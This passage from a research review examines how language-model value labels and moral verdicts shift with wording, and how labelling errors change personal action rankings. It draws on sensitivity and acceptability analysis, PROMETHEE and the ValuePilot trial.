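In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They rewrote 302 dilemmas in up to three ways. One version makes the benefit of breaking the rule explicit ("to prevent greater loss of life"), one adds vivid suffering ("terrified screams"), and one replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker ("your family"). They gave each version to 22 models 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the answers. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

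In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, replacing strangers with family raised rule-breaking by 12.2 points, describing suffering vividly raised it by 10.5, and adding an explicit benefit raised it by 8.3. These effects were similar in size, but most models reacted most to the explicit benefit. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas also poorly predicted whether it shifted on the same dilemmas as they did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human majority in 65% of the original cases, and its shifts correlated with human shifts at between 0.28 and 0.50. OpenHermes, an older open model, agreed in only 35% of cases, but two of its three correlations were above 0.5. These correlations are imprecise because with 20 dilemmas, chance alone can easily produce values up to about 0.45. Only three of the 18 correlations that Sauter and Schirmer list for the best model from each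 provider are higher.

The three rewrites should affect value labels differently. Saving strangers supports universal concern and saving your family supports caring, so switching between them should change the labels. An action labeller should probably give the rescue much the same labels with or without the screams, because Sauter and Schirmer kept the physical consequences the same. The study recorded only the final choice, so we cannot tell whether a model judged the action's effects differently or gave the same effects different weights. Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they had no comparison with irrelevant additions, so some of the shift might come from adding any text at all.

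Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made such a comparison using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways meant to keep the conflict the same. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all 100 kept it the same. Four models then blamed the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict.

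| What changed | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (at least one different verdict in three runs) | 8.3% |
| An irrelevant detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive sentence | 10.8% |
| The narration (a neutral retelling in the first or third person) | 24.3% |
| Place of the instructions (moved to the system prompt) | 22.5% |
| Order of the answer (explanation before verdict) | 22.8% |
| No instructions (verdict inferred from free-form advice) | 55.0% |

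Irrelevant details changed no more verdicts than repeating the question did, while retelling the story in another voice changed about a quarter of verdicts. The 55% figure for free-form advice is less reliable because a language model turned the advice into a verdict, and human annotators agreed with each other on that task only 66.1% of the time.

In one post, a man's girlfriend suffers severe anxiety after having caffeine. When she asks for a cup of Earl Grey, he asks if she is sure and tries to change her mind. Three of the four models blamed no one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". With this change, three of the four models blamed him, and their explanations mentioned her autonomy.

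His certainty could be evidence of his attitude, so changing the verdict might be defensible. But the labels for what he did should stay the same, because questioning the tea supports her health and opposes her autonomy however sure he sounds. An action labeller should therefore receive a plain description of the action, without the person's defence of it.

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal some of the verdicts that depend on wording. When a model's verdict on a post varied between repeats, it was also more likely to change when the post was rewritten. The paper gives two ranges for this correlation across the models, 0.23 to 0.49 and 0.37 to 0.71. But a model can give consistent verdicts across repeats and still be sensitive to wording. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times for 96.1% of the posts, yet changed 17.2% of its verdicts when the narration changed.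 For a value labeller, a better check is to describe the action in two or three different voices and compare the labels.

We cannot apply these percentages directly to value labels. A verdict combines everything in a story, so a small change in one consideration can change the verdict. A label concerns only one value, so it might be more stable. But verdicts that no one or everyone was to blame were the least stable, and a label of "either" might be unstable too because it also lies between two clear answers.

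### Recognising that someone is torn

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognise when neither "yes" nor "no" is the right answer. It collects 345 long dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government, and describes a "Character A" with particular values for each. The model was asked whether Character A would find an action acceptable, and could answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". In some descriptions the character gives both sides equal weight, so the correct answer is "ambiguous". In others the character is drawn to both sides but gives one priority. Three students who labelled the cases without knowing the intended answers agreed almost perfectly, with an average kappa of 0.985.

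| Model | Correct when both sides weigh the same | Correct when one side comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 62.9% | 85.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12.5% | 97.0% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so GPT-5 and DeepSeek 3.1 did worse than chance on the evenly balanced cases. Both tended to pick a side, and lack of knowledge cannot explain scores that low. GPT-5 did much better, at 59.9%, when the description included how the character moved from favoring one side to giving both equal weight.

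The written reasoning shows one way this happens. In a case about debiting a customer's account without consent to save an employee's job, Qwen3-32B first wrote that the answer might be no, then that the character might see the debit as a necessary evil, and finally answered "no". As with Kaleido's label for the stolen candy, the explanation included both sides but the answer reflected only one. Lee and colleagues found that favouring one side early and sticking to it were both more common in failed answers.

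CLASH tests ties between two values, which a system doesn't have to recognise if it labels each value separately. If an action supports one value and opposes another equally, and the person gives both the same weight, the weighted sum is 0 without any judgement about ambivalence. The results are therefore a reason to ask a model for one label per value instead of an overall verdict. They are more worrying for mixed effects on a single value, such as the effects of the job abroad on the mother's welfare, because the model again has to express two opposite effects in one answer, though CLASH doesn't measure this case. Asking separately how the action supports the value and how it opposes it would at least remove the need to choose.

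Accuracy also fell when Lee and colleagues put the question in the first person instead of asking about the character in the third person. Together with the Reddit results, this suggests writing all the options in a ranking from the same point of view. If one option is in the first person and another is in the third, their labels may differ because of the narration.

A test of action labels could combine these designs. Each action would have one version with a relevant fact changed, one with an irrelevant fact changed, and one with a second, opposite effect on the same value. People would label every version without seeing the model's answers. The useful results would be how often the model's label changes when it should and how often it changes when it shouldn't. The second rate matters because a model that changed its label after every edit would pass a test made only of relevant changes.

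### Guessing, keeping the uncertainty or asking

When a fact is missing, a system can reasonably guess it if one version of the facts is far more common. Most people who phone a sick friend probably know her well enough to judge whether she wants a call, so "supports" is a fair default. But a label based on a guess looks exactly like one based on known facts, so the user has no reason to correct it.

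The system can instead keep the uncertainty by storing a label for each version of the facts and passing the labels and their probabilities to the ranking. This takes more work but shows the person what the answer depends on.

It can also ask the person, but asking takes the person's time, so it makes sense mainly when the answer could change which action comes first. Suppose caring has a weight of 0.5 and nothing else separates phoning the friend from sending her a card. Phoning scores +0.4 if she wants company and −0.4 if she needs sleep. If the card scores +0.1, the answer determines which action comes first, so the question is worth asking. If the card scores +0.5, it comes first either way.

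Models may need an explicit option to withhold an answer. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests on unaltered posts, models gave no verdict in 0.2% of cases when they had to explain and then choose a category, and in 2.0% when the instructions were in the system prompt. Without instructions to judge, they gave none in 21.0%. Some of those responses were advice, so the 21.0% doesn't measure how often models withheld a verdict because information was missing. The difference still suggests that a labeller with a fixed list of answers will seldom indicate that a fact is missing. The prompt could include a separate request for any fact that would reverse the label, which could then become a question for the person.

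The right question depends on which of the four cases applies. For the phone call, it is whether the friend is likely to be asleep. For the refused loan, more facts won't help, and the useful question is whether this person sees the refusal as caring. For the job abroad, the person deciding may already know everything relevant, so the system should show her the support and the opposition separately and let her decide how much each counts.

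## Calculations of when a wrong label changes the ranking

A wrong label changes a ranking only if it moves one action past another. When the ranking uses a weighted sum, we can calculate how large an error must be to do this and how often that is likely to happen. The figures for the business-plan example and the other invented cases come from such calculations, not from published results.

### The reversal condition

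Take two actions, a and b, where a has the higher score when every label is correct. The gap between them is

gap = score(a) − score(b) = w₁ · [l(a, 1) − l(b, 1)] + … + wₙ · [l(a, n) − l(b, n)]

If the labeller rates b too high on value k by an amount e, b's score rises by wₖ · e. The two actions swap places when

wₖ · e > gap

Rating action a too low by e has the same effect. An error in the opposite direction widens the gap, so these two actions stay in the right order.

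Giving a full-strength label the wrong sign changes the score by twice the value's weight, while missing the value changes it by the weight once. A wrong sign on a value with a weight of 0.1 therefore changes the score by 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 change from missing a value with a weight of 0.3.

Ana and Ben stand for the two people in the business-plan example. Ana's weights were 0.3 for honesty, 0.6 for feelings and 0.1 for long-term interests, and her scores were +0.2 for praise, 0 for evasion and −0.2 for frank criticism. Ben's weights for the same values were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and his scores were +0.6 for frank criticism, 0 for evasion and −0.6 for praise.

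If the labeller misses the harm to the friend's feelings and gives criticism 0 instead of −1 on that value, Ana's score for criticism rises by 0.6, from −0.2 to +0.4, and criticism moves from last place to first in her ranking. Ben's score rises by only 0.2, from +0.6 to +0.8, and his ranking stays the same. The more a person cares about a value, the more a wrong label on it changes their scores.

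### Accuracy per label and accuracy of the ranking

The example has nine labels, one for each pair of reply and value. Raters approved 92% of Kaleido's valences. If each label has a 92% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right is 47% (0.92⁹). With 19 values instead of three, there would be 57 labels, and the chance that all of them are right would be less than 1%.

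The rankings are much better than this suggests, because many errors leave the order intact. If every label must be −1, 0 or +1, each of the nine can be wrong in two ways, which makes 18 possible single errors. Only six of them move praise out of first place in Ana's ranking. In Ben's ranking, only one error, labeling frank criticism as opposing honesty, puts another reply ahead of criticism. Three others produce a tie for first place.

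Several labels can also be wrong at once. If each label has an 8% chance of being wrong, with its two wrong answers equally likely, praise stays alone in first place for Ana about 79% of the time. She would get the wrong top action, or a tie, about one time in five. Criticism stays alone in first place for Ben about 86% of the time and ties for first another 8% of the time. Both the 79% and the 86% are higher than 47%.

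### Random errors

Labels with a finer scale can also be slightly wrong. The simplest model gives every label an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of s. The variance of an action's score is then s² times the sum of the squared weights. Comparing two actions doubles the variance, so the error in the gap has a standard deviation of

s · √(2 · (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²))

The probability of a reversal is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the true gap divided by this number.

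Ana's squared weights add up to 0.46. If s is 0.3, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.29. Her top two actions are 0.2 apart, or about 0.7 standard deviations, so they swap about 24% of the time. Ben's squared weights add up to 0.44, which gives almost the same standard deviation for the same s, but his top two actions swap only 2% of the time because they are 0.6 apart.

Spreading the weight over more values reduces the noise because the errors partly cancel. Someone who cared equally about all 19 Schwartz values would have only a 2% chance of a reversal at a gap of 0.2. But the correct labels would also partly cancel, so gaps that large would probably be less common.

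A value of 0.3 for s is roughly in line with the errors in one rater study. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared labels with the consensus on a scale from 0 to 6. The root-mean-square error, which penalises large errors more than an average does, was 1.45 for GPT-4o and 1.74 for single raters. Dividing by 6 gives errors of 0.24 and 0.29 as a share of a full-strength label. If s is 0.24, Ana's chance of a reversal falls to 19%. The errors in an action ranking could well be larger, because the study's scale could not record opposition, so no label could have the wrong sign, and because the consensus may differ from Ana's own view of an action.

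Real errors are also less regular than the formula assumes. When the correct label is +1, an error can only lower it. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) points out that people mislabel hard examples more often, which simulations that flip labels at random ignore. The paper's example-dependent simulated errors were closer to human errors than random flips were. For a personal ranking, the hard examples are probably actions with mixed or context-dependent effects. The formula may understate the risk for these and overstate it for clearly described actions with one obvious effect.

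A brief literature search found no published simulation that adds errors to value labels and counts how often people's rankings change. The nearest work is research on decisions with several criteria, where the criteria correspond to values. For example, *Simulation Techniques for the Sensitivity Analysis of Multicriteria Decision-Models* (Butler et al., 1997) varies all the weights at once, but not the scores of the alternatives. A study of value labels could start from human labels, add errors that depend on each item's difficulty, and rank the actions with real people's profiles.

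### Systematic errors

Errors with a common cause can do more or less damage than independent ones, depending on which labels they affect. A bias that moves every action's label for a value by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, because the gaps between actions stay the same.

Errors that actions only partly share also make a reversal less likely. If the errors in different actions' labels for the same value have a correlation of 0.5, Ana's chance of a reversal falls from 24% to 16%. This is a reason to have one model label all the options under the same instructions instead of combining labels from different sources.

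A bias shared by all the labels may not cancel if the scale caps some of them. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to every label for the friend's feelings but cannot go above +1. Criticism rises from −1 to −0.5 and evasion from 0 to +0.5, while praise stays at +1. Ana's scores become +0.3 for evasion, +0.2 for praise and +0.1 for criticism, so evasion wrongly comes first.

A bias from the wording of an action's description affects only that action, so none of it cancels when actions are compared. A flattering description of the evasive answer might make each of its labels 0.25 too high. Because the weights add up to 1, its score rises by 0.25, which puts the evasive answer above praise in Ana's ranking. Spreading the weight over more values doesn't reduce the error, because every label is too high by the same amount. If each action instead has one random error shared by all its labels, still with a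 standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of a reversal rises from 24% to 32% for Ana and from 2% to 8% for Ben.

A bias can also depend on the value and the direction of the effect. A model might detect when an action pleases someone but miss when it hurts them. Praise would then keep its +1 for the friend's feelings, while criticism would get 0 instead of −1. The same missed harm put criticism first for Ana, but a biased model would repeat the error across many decisions, always to the disadvantage of the people who care most about feelings.

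Repeated labelling reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Averaging four independent sets of labels would halve s and cut Ana's chance of a reversal from 24% to 8%. Four runs of the same model on the same description share the model's biases, so they are not independent. GPT-4.1's moral verdicts, for example, barely varied between runs but often changed with the narration.

### Choosing the top of many actions

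The labels of the top-ranked action tend to be too favourable, even when no label is biased, because an action is more likely to come first if its errors raise its score. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that we should expect the chosen alternative to be worth less than its estimate even if the estimates are unbiased.

The effect grows with the number of candidates. If all the actions are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors, the winner is overrated on average by 0.85 standard deviations among three actions, 1.54 among ten and 2.51 among a hundred. With Ana's weights and an s of 0.3, the error in one action's score has a standard deviation of 0.20, so the winner's score would be too high by an average of 0.17, 0.31 and 0.51 respectively. The effect shrinks as the actions' true values move apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they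 corrected some of their original numbers for this case.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a study of systems that choose the best-measured of several candidate changes, gives a formula that covers both cases. Apart from any error common to all candidates, the winner's measured score is too high on average by

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ depends only on the number of candidates and equals 0.85 for three. If the scores contain no error, h² is 1 and the winner isn't overrated. If the actions are all equally good, h² is 0 and the formula gives the figures above.

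An overrated winner may still be the best choice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which examines what happens when a system optimises an imperfect measure of reward, gives the expected true score of a candidate when the errors are independent of the true scores and average zero:

expected true score = average + (measured score − average) · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

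The fraction at the end is the same share as h². If every action has the same error variance, the formula pulls all the scores towards the average by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. If some actions have noisier labels, the order can change. Say the average score is 0, a clearly described action scores 0.5 with a share of 0.9, and a vaguely described one scores 0.6 with a share of 0.5. Their expected true scores are 0.45 and 0.30, so the clearly described action should rank first.

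If this simple noise were the only problem, the true reward would always rise with the measured reward. In the paper's experiments it did not always rise, so either the noise was of another kind or something else had gone wrong. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), selecting harder on a measure with normally distributed errors weakens its correlation with the goal only slowly, but if the errors are occasionally enormous, the correlation can become negative.

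A scale from −1 to +1 limits the size of each labelling error, but the error from missing a value can still be large compared with the gaps between actions' scores. Suppose the best action has a true score of 0.4 and each rival has a true score of 0.2, which includes opposition to a value with a weight of 0.3. If the labeller misses that opposition, the rival's score rises to 0.5 and it outranks the best action. If each rival has an independent 4% chance of such a miss, at least one outranks the best action 8% of the time when there are two rivals and 87% of the time when there are 50. A system that ranks many actions should therefore relabel the top few, preferably with a different model or a person, before recommending one.

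### Sensitivity analysis

Researchers who study decisions with several criteria have long had methods for tracing how errors affect a ranking. Triantaphyllou and Sanchez (1997) begin *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multicriteria Decision-Making Methods* by observing that the data in such problems are often imprecise and changeable. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998) explain in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making* that the method changes one weight or score at a time and checks whether any options switch places in the ranking. The most critical score is the one that needs the smallest change to make them switch.

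Their survey includes a weighted sum in which three alternatives score 22.0, 21.5 and 20.0. The runner-up scores 15 on a criterion with a weight of 0.40 and takes the lead if that score rises by more than 0.5 / 0.40 = 1.25, so an error of less than 10% in that score is enough to change the winner. Other rankings are more robust. BPMSG's online guide *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP* compares three houses. The most critical score is one house's rating for financing, which would have to rise from 27.9% to 48.3% to change that house's rank.

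For value labels, the smallest change is again the gap divided by the weight, but the label must also stay between −1 and +1. The table shows how wrong a single label would have to be for praise to lose first place in Ana's ranking.

| Label | Correct label | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Praise, friend's feelings | +1 | Fall by more than 0.33 |
| Evasion, friend's feelings | 0 | Rise by more than 0.33 |
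| Evasion, honesty | 0 | Rise by more than 0.67 |
| Criticism, friend's feelings | −1 | Rise by more than 0.67 |
| The other five labels | | No change is enough |

None of the three labels for long-term interests can change Ana's top action, because she gives that value a weight of only 0.1. Only the honesty label for criticism can change Ben's top action. Criticism loses first place in his ranking if that label falls from +1 to below 0.

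Changing several labels together can represent systematic errors. *Novel types of sensitivity analysis for additive multiple criteria decision making methods* (1995) covers changes in all the alternatives' scores on certain criteria and changes in one alternative's scores. In a ranking of actions, the first would correspond to a bias about particular values, and the second to a bias from the wording of one action.

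Wrong weights can also change the ranking. Praise stays first for Ana as long as feelings have more than half of the total weight. Their weight is now 0.6, so a drop of 0.1 or more would end praise's lead. *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model* (O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues, 2026) studies such limits. If Ana's weights come from a short questionnaire, an error of 0.1 may be at least as likely as a serious labelling error.

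The main weakness of changing one label at a time is that it misses the combined effect of small errors. If the labeller rates evasion 0.35 too high on honesty and 0.2 too high on feelings, neither error reaches its limit in the table. Together, they raise Ana's score for evasion by 0.105 + 0.12 = 0.225, which puts it ahead of praise.

### Acceptability analysis

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, introduced by Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) in *SMAA*, varies all the uncertain numbers at once by replacing each with a probability distribution. A computer draws a value from every distribution, calculates the scores, ranks the alternatives, and repeats this many times. An alternative's acceptability index is the share of draws in which it comes first. *SMAA-2* extends the method to the other ranks.

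We can apply this to the business-plan example by keeping each person's weights fixed and giving every label a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Reply | First for Ana | First for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 72% | 0% |
| Evasive answer | 23% | 2% |
| Frank criticism | 5% | 98% |

Both people would see a clear winner in an ordinary ranking. The percentages show that Ben's winner is secure, while Ana's depends on labels the system may have got wrong. The calculation takes little compute, since about 9,600 draws are enough to estimate each share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

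These percentages are reliable only if the assumed errors are realistic. The system has to centre its distributions on the labels it has, which may be wrong. If those labels omit the harm to the friend's feelings, Ana's scores are +0.4 for criticism, +0.2 for praise and 0 for evasion. The gaps are the same size as before, so the analysis puts criticism first in 72% of draws, praise in 23% and evasion in 5%, which makes the wrong ranking look as reliable as the right one. Each label's distribution should therefore include some chance of a missed value or a wrong sign, as well as small errors around the given number.

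Lahdelma and colleagues designed the method mainly for people who have not stated their weights. For each alternative, it finds the weights that would make that alternative the preferred one. If the three labels for each reply are correct and all combinations of weights are equally likely, criticism comes first in 75% of cases and praise in 25%. The average weights of the people who would choose praise, known as the central weight vector, are 0.17 for honesty, 0.67 for feelings and 0.17 for long-term interests. For criticism, they are 0.39, 0.22 and 0.39. A user who finds questionnaires tiresome could instead choose which of these two profiles is more like her.

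The method also gives a confidence factor, the probability that an alternative comes first under its own central weights when the scores are uncertain. With label errors of 0.3, the factor is 99% for criticism and 86% for praise. A low confidence factor would mean the labels are too inaccurate for the decision, even for the people the alternative should appeal to most.

### Declining to rank near ties

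The system can report two actions as too close to rank. A simple rule is to rank one action above another only if the chance of a reversal is below 10%. When s is 0.3, this requires a gap of at least 0.37 for Ana and 0.36 for Ben. Criticism clearly ranks first for Ben. For Ana, praise ranks above criticism because they are 0.4 apart, but evasion is too close to both to be ranked against either.

The system therefore shouldn't call all three actions equal just because two of them each tie with the third. It could show Ana that either praise or evasion may be best and that criticism ranks below praise. A stricter rule would produce fewer wrong rankings but leave more pairs unranked. If most of a person's options are unranked, the system gives her little beyond the labels.

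Another family of methods, PROMETHEE, uses thresholds when comparing actions on each value. The personal action ranking system *ValuePilot* (2025) uses it. A difference below the indifference threshold counts as no preference (Corrente, Figueira and Greco, 2013, *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods*). Above that threshold, the preference rises steadily until the difference reaches a second threshold, beyond which any difference counts as a full preference, however large it is.

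The upper threshold can protect a ranking from a single large error. If any difference of 1 or more counts as a full preference, praise scores 0.6 in Ana's comparison because it is better on feelings, and criticism scores 0.4 because it is better on the other two values. If the labeller misses the harm to the friend's feelings, the difference on feelings falls from 2 to 1 but still counts in full. Praise therefore stays first for Ana, whereas the weighted sum puts criticism first. However, the method would give the same weight to a small hurt and a devastating one if both were above the threshold.

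PROMETHEE I, one version of the method, can also leave two alternatives unranked. It computes one total for how strongly an alternative is preferred to the others and another for how strongly the others are preferred to it. If one alternative is better on the first total and the other is better on the second, PROMETHEE I treats them as incomparable. This doesn't mean they are nearly tied, since the difference between them may be large.

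Corrente and colleagues combine PROMETHEE with acceptability analysis in an example where a dean chooses among eight students for a scholarship. The students have marks in mathematics, physics and literature, and the computer tries 100,000 sets of weights consistent with two preferences the dean has stated. When the two leading students are compared, one is preferred in 36% of cases, the other in 39%, and they are incomparable in the remaining 25%. PROMETHEE II, which forces a complete ranking, puts the better mathematician first in 54% of cases and the better physicist in 45%. But the mathematician drops to fourth place or lower in about 10% of cases, while the physicist is always in the top three. A cautious dean might prefer the physicist for this reason, which the first-place percentages alone would not show.

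### Choosing which label to check

As with missing facts, a system should ask mainly about the labels most likely to change the person's top choice. Similarly, Triantaphyllou and colleagues recommend that a decision maker first estimate all the data roughly, then estimate the more critical data more accurately.

Checking labels for a ranking differs from cleaning a dataset. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes how to choose which labels people should re-check on a limited budget, and it measures success by the percentage of labels corrected, so correcting any wrong label counts as progress. In Ana's ranking, five of the nine labels cannot change the top action by themselves, so checking them first would waste her time even if several were wrong.

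The chance that a wrong label changes the ranking depends on both how far the label has to move and how large its error is likely to be. If a label has to move by 0.33 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error changes the ranking well under 1% of the time. If another label has to move by 0.67 but its error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the ranking changes about 9% of the time, so the system should check that label first. The standard deviations could come from rater studies, which found much more disagreement about caring than about personal security.

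We can also estimate how much a check is worth. Let d be the gap to the top action, and let t be the weight of the value times the standard deviation of the label's error. If the person's answer reveals the correct label and she then chooses the best action, her expected gain is

t · [φ(d/t) − (d/t) · Q(d/t)]

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Q is the area to the right of that point. With standard deviations of 0.3, checking how evasion affects the friend's feelings gains Ana 0.012 points on average, while checking evasion's label for honesty gains her 0.0004, about a thirtieth as much. Both gains are small because most checks confirm the current order. If answering a question takes Ana more effort than the gain is worth to her, the system should just show that praise and evasion are close.

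The feelings labels for praise and evasion are equally critical, and only the difference between them affects the ranking. The system can therefore cover both by asking how much better the friend would feel after praise than after an evasive answer. It should ask this before showing its own labels, since annotators who see a model's suggestions often adopt them.

The same procedure can catch the missed harm that acceptability analysis did not. When the label misses this harm, criticism leads Ana's ranking by 0.2. The most critical label is the 0 for the friend's feelings, which has to fall by only 0.33 to put praise ahead. If Ana were asked about this label, she would say that frank criticism hurts her friend, and correcting it would return praise to first place.

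## Trials of whole systems against people's own choices

A personal ranking can be wrong even when every label is right. The profile may misstate what the person cares about, the rule may combine labels and weights badly, or the person may choose for a reason that none of the listed values covers. Researchers can test all of these parts together by having people rank their own options and comparing their rankings with the system's. *ValuePilot* reports such a test with 40 people. Studies of chatbot replies, social media feeds and advice have tested other parts of the process, and some come closer to isolating the effect of the labels.

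### How ValuePilot ranks actions

The system uses six values: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. Energy covers physical needs such as food, sleep and exercise. For a given set of target values, GPT-4 wrote a scene at home without naming the values, listed ten actions for the main character, and scored each action from −1 to +1 on each value. A separate GPT-4 session then identified the values from the text alone, and the team discarded examples where these didn't match the target values. Four reviewers removed implausible actions and inconsistent scores, leaving 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions.

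A small network built on the language model T5 learned to reproduce these scores for both scenarios and actions. On test scenarios, 66.7% of its scores were within 0.2 of the reference score and 40.0% were within 0.05. Its average error was 0.19, compared with 0.24 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of four prompted language models. The third of its scores outside the 0.2 margin were therefore off by roughly 0.35 to 0.53 on average. In the earlier calculations, an error of just over 0.33 in one label was enough to change Ana's top action.

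GPT-4 produced the reference scores, which were then reviewed. The network had trained on thousands of similar scores, while the prompted models had not been trained on GPT-4's use of the scale. The test therefore measures agreement with reviewed machine labels, not with labels that people wrote independently. It covers only the scores for scenarios, and the error for actions may differ.

Some of the correct answers were probably easy. In about 42% of the test scenario-value pairs, the value was not one of the scenario's targets. If those values count as 0, a rule that always answers 0 would be within 0.2 at least 42% of the time. Three of the four prompted models did about as well, at 41% to 43%.

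To rank actions for a person, the system needs her rating of each value's importance, from 0 to 1. It first stretches the rating p with an S-shaped curve:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 · (p − 0.5)))

Ratings of 0.4 and 0.6 become weights of 0.27 and 0.73, while ratings of 0.8 and 1 become weights of 0.95 and 0.99. A person who rates her most important value 1 and her second most important 0.8 therefore gives them nearly equal weight.

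The system then adjusts each label l according to how well its size matches the value's importance:

d = 1 − | |l| − p′ |

r = 0.3 · d + 0.7 · l

Here d is the preference term and r is the adjusted label. The inner absolute value bars remove the label's sign, so an action that strongly opposes an important value gets the same bonus as one that strongly supports it.

| Importance of the value | Supports (+1) | No effect (0) | Opposes (−1) |
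|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.85 | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| 0 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 |

For a value of top importance, full support adds 1.0 to an action's score compared with no effect, but full opposition subtracts only 0.4. The imbalance reverses for a value of no importance, but it hardly matters there because the value has almost no weight.

This can change which action ranks first. One scenario in the questionnaire is about two housemates and the last glass of orange juice. Suppose one of them rates fairness at 1 and happiness at 0.6, which become weights of 0.99 and 0.73. Drinking the juice is labeled −1 for fairness and +1 for happiness, and leaving it in the fridge is labeled 0 for both. With these original labels, drinking it scores −0.99 + 0.73 = −0.26, so leaving it ranks first. The adjusted labels for drinking it are −0.40 for fairness and +0.84 for happiness,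 so it scores −0.40 + 0.61 = +0.21 and ranks first, even though fairness matters more to her.

The same imbalance makes some label errors less harmful. If the network misses the unfairness altogether, the adjusted label is wrong by 0.4 instead of 1. Missing a harm changes the ranking less because the ranking already gives that harm too little weight.

Next, the system multiplies each adjusted label by a factor based on the value's relevance to the scenario. The factor ranges only from 0.50 to 0.73, so an irrelevant value still has about two thirds of the influence it would have at full relevance.

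Finally, PROMETHEE compares the actions in pairs. For each value, it calculates how strongly one action is preferable to the other from the difference in their scores:

preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

It multiplies these preferences by the weights p′ and sums them over the six values. An action's final score is the average preference for it over the other actions minus the average preference for them over it.

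This version uses neither of the PROMETHEE thresholds described earlier, so it lacks the protection that the upper threshold gives against a single large error. Two actions can never differ by much more than 1 on any one value, and the preference curve is almost straight over that range. The method therefore works much like a weighted sum of the adjusted labels, and the reversal condition applies to it approximately.

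### The trial with 40 people

The questionnaire had 11 scenarios, such as sharing out chores among roommates or planning a family weekend. The participants, more than half of them students, rated the six values, practised on three other scenarios and then rated the values again. For each action, they ticked the values it represented. They then ranked the actions by how willing they would be to choose each one. The instructions also asked them to rank the actions in line with their stated values, so their rankings may match their value profiles more closely than their ordinary decisions would.

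The team's main measure, order similarity, is the overlap between the top of a person's ranking and the top of the system's, averaged over every depth. At depth 2, for example, the overlap is the share of the person's top two actions that are also in the system's top two. If a person ranks four actions 1, 2, 3, 4 and the system ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the overlaps at depths 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the order similarity is 75%.

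The measure gives high scores even to poor rankings, because both lists always contain the same actions at full depth. With n actions, a random order has an expected score of

(n + 1) / (2n)

A random ranking would score 62.5% on average for questions with four actions, 60% for five and 58.3% for six. The questionnaire has four questions with four actions, four with five and three with six, so chance is 60.5% overall. A ranking that reversed every participant's order would still score 41%. A random ranking would match a participant's first choice 20.9% of the time.

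| Ranking | Order similarity | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| Without the scenario factor | 70.0% | 43.6% |
| Without the preference term | 68.9% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 38.0% |
| Without the person's weights | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| Action labels only | 60.2% | 32.3% |
| Random order | 60.5% | 20.9% |

On both measures, the full system gets about 32% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and GPT-5 gets about 22%. GPT-5 was given each participant's ratings, definitions of the values, and two other participants' ratings and rankings as examples. The gap between the two systems is clearer for order similarity, where the reported margins are below one percentage point, than for first choices, where each system's margin is about four points.

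Most of the system's success depends on the profile. When the team removed the weights, order similarity fell almost to chance. This drop is also indirect evidence that the labels contain useful information, since the weights could not have helped if the labels were noise. The trial doesn't show how much better the rankings would be with more accurate labels.

The evidence for the preference term is weaker than the table suggests. The team chose the term's share of 0.3 through a search that compared the system's rankings with human choices. The 40 participants' rankings are the only human choices the paper describes, so the search probably used the same answers as the final test. Removing the term is the same as setting its share to 0, so if the search included 0, the chosen setting could not do worse than the version without the term on the measure used for the search. Testing the setting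 on new people would show whether the gain of 4.2 points is real and whether people penalise opposition as little as the formula does.

The paper also compares PROMETHEE with other ways of combining the scores. The analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from pairwise comparisons, reached 72.9%, almost the same as PROMETHEE. Multi-attribute utility theory, which usually adds up weighted scores, reached 67.1%. Because this version of PROMETHEE is close to a weighted sum, such a large gap probably comes from differences in how the team set up the methods rather than from PROMETHEE's comparison of actions in pairs.

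Another useful comparison would rank the actions for each person by how popular they were with the other 39 participants. Many people might share the same favourite, such as splitting the juice with the housemate. This ranking would show how well a system can rank actions without any labels or profile.

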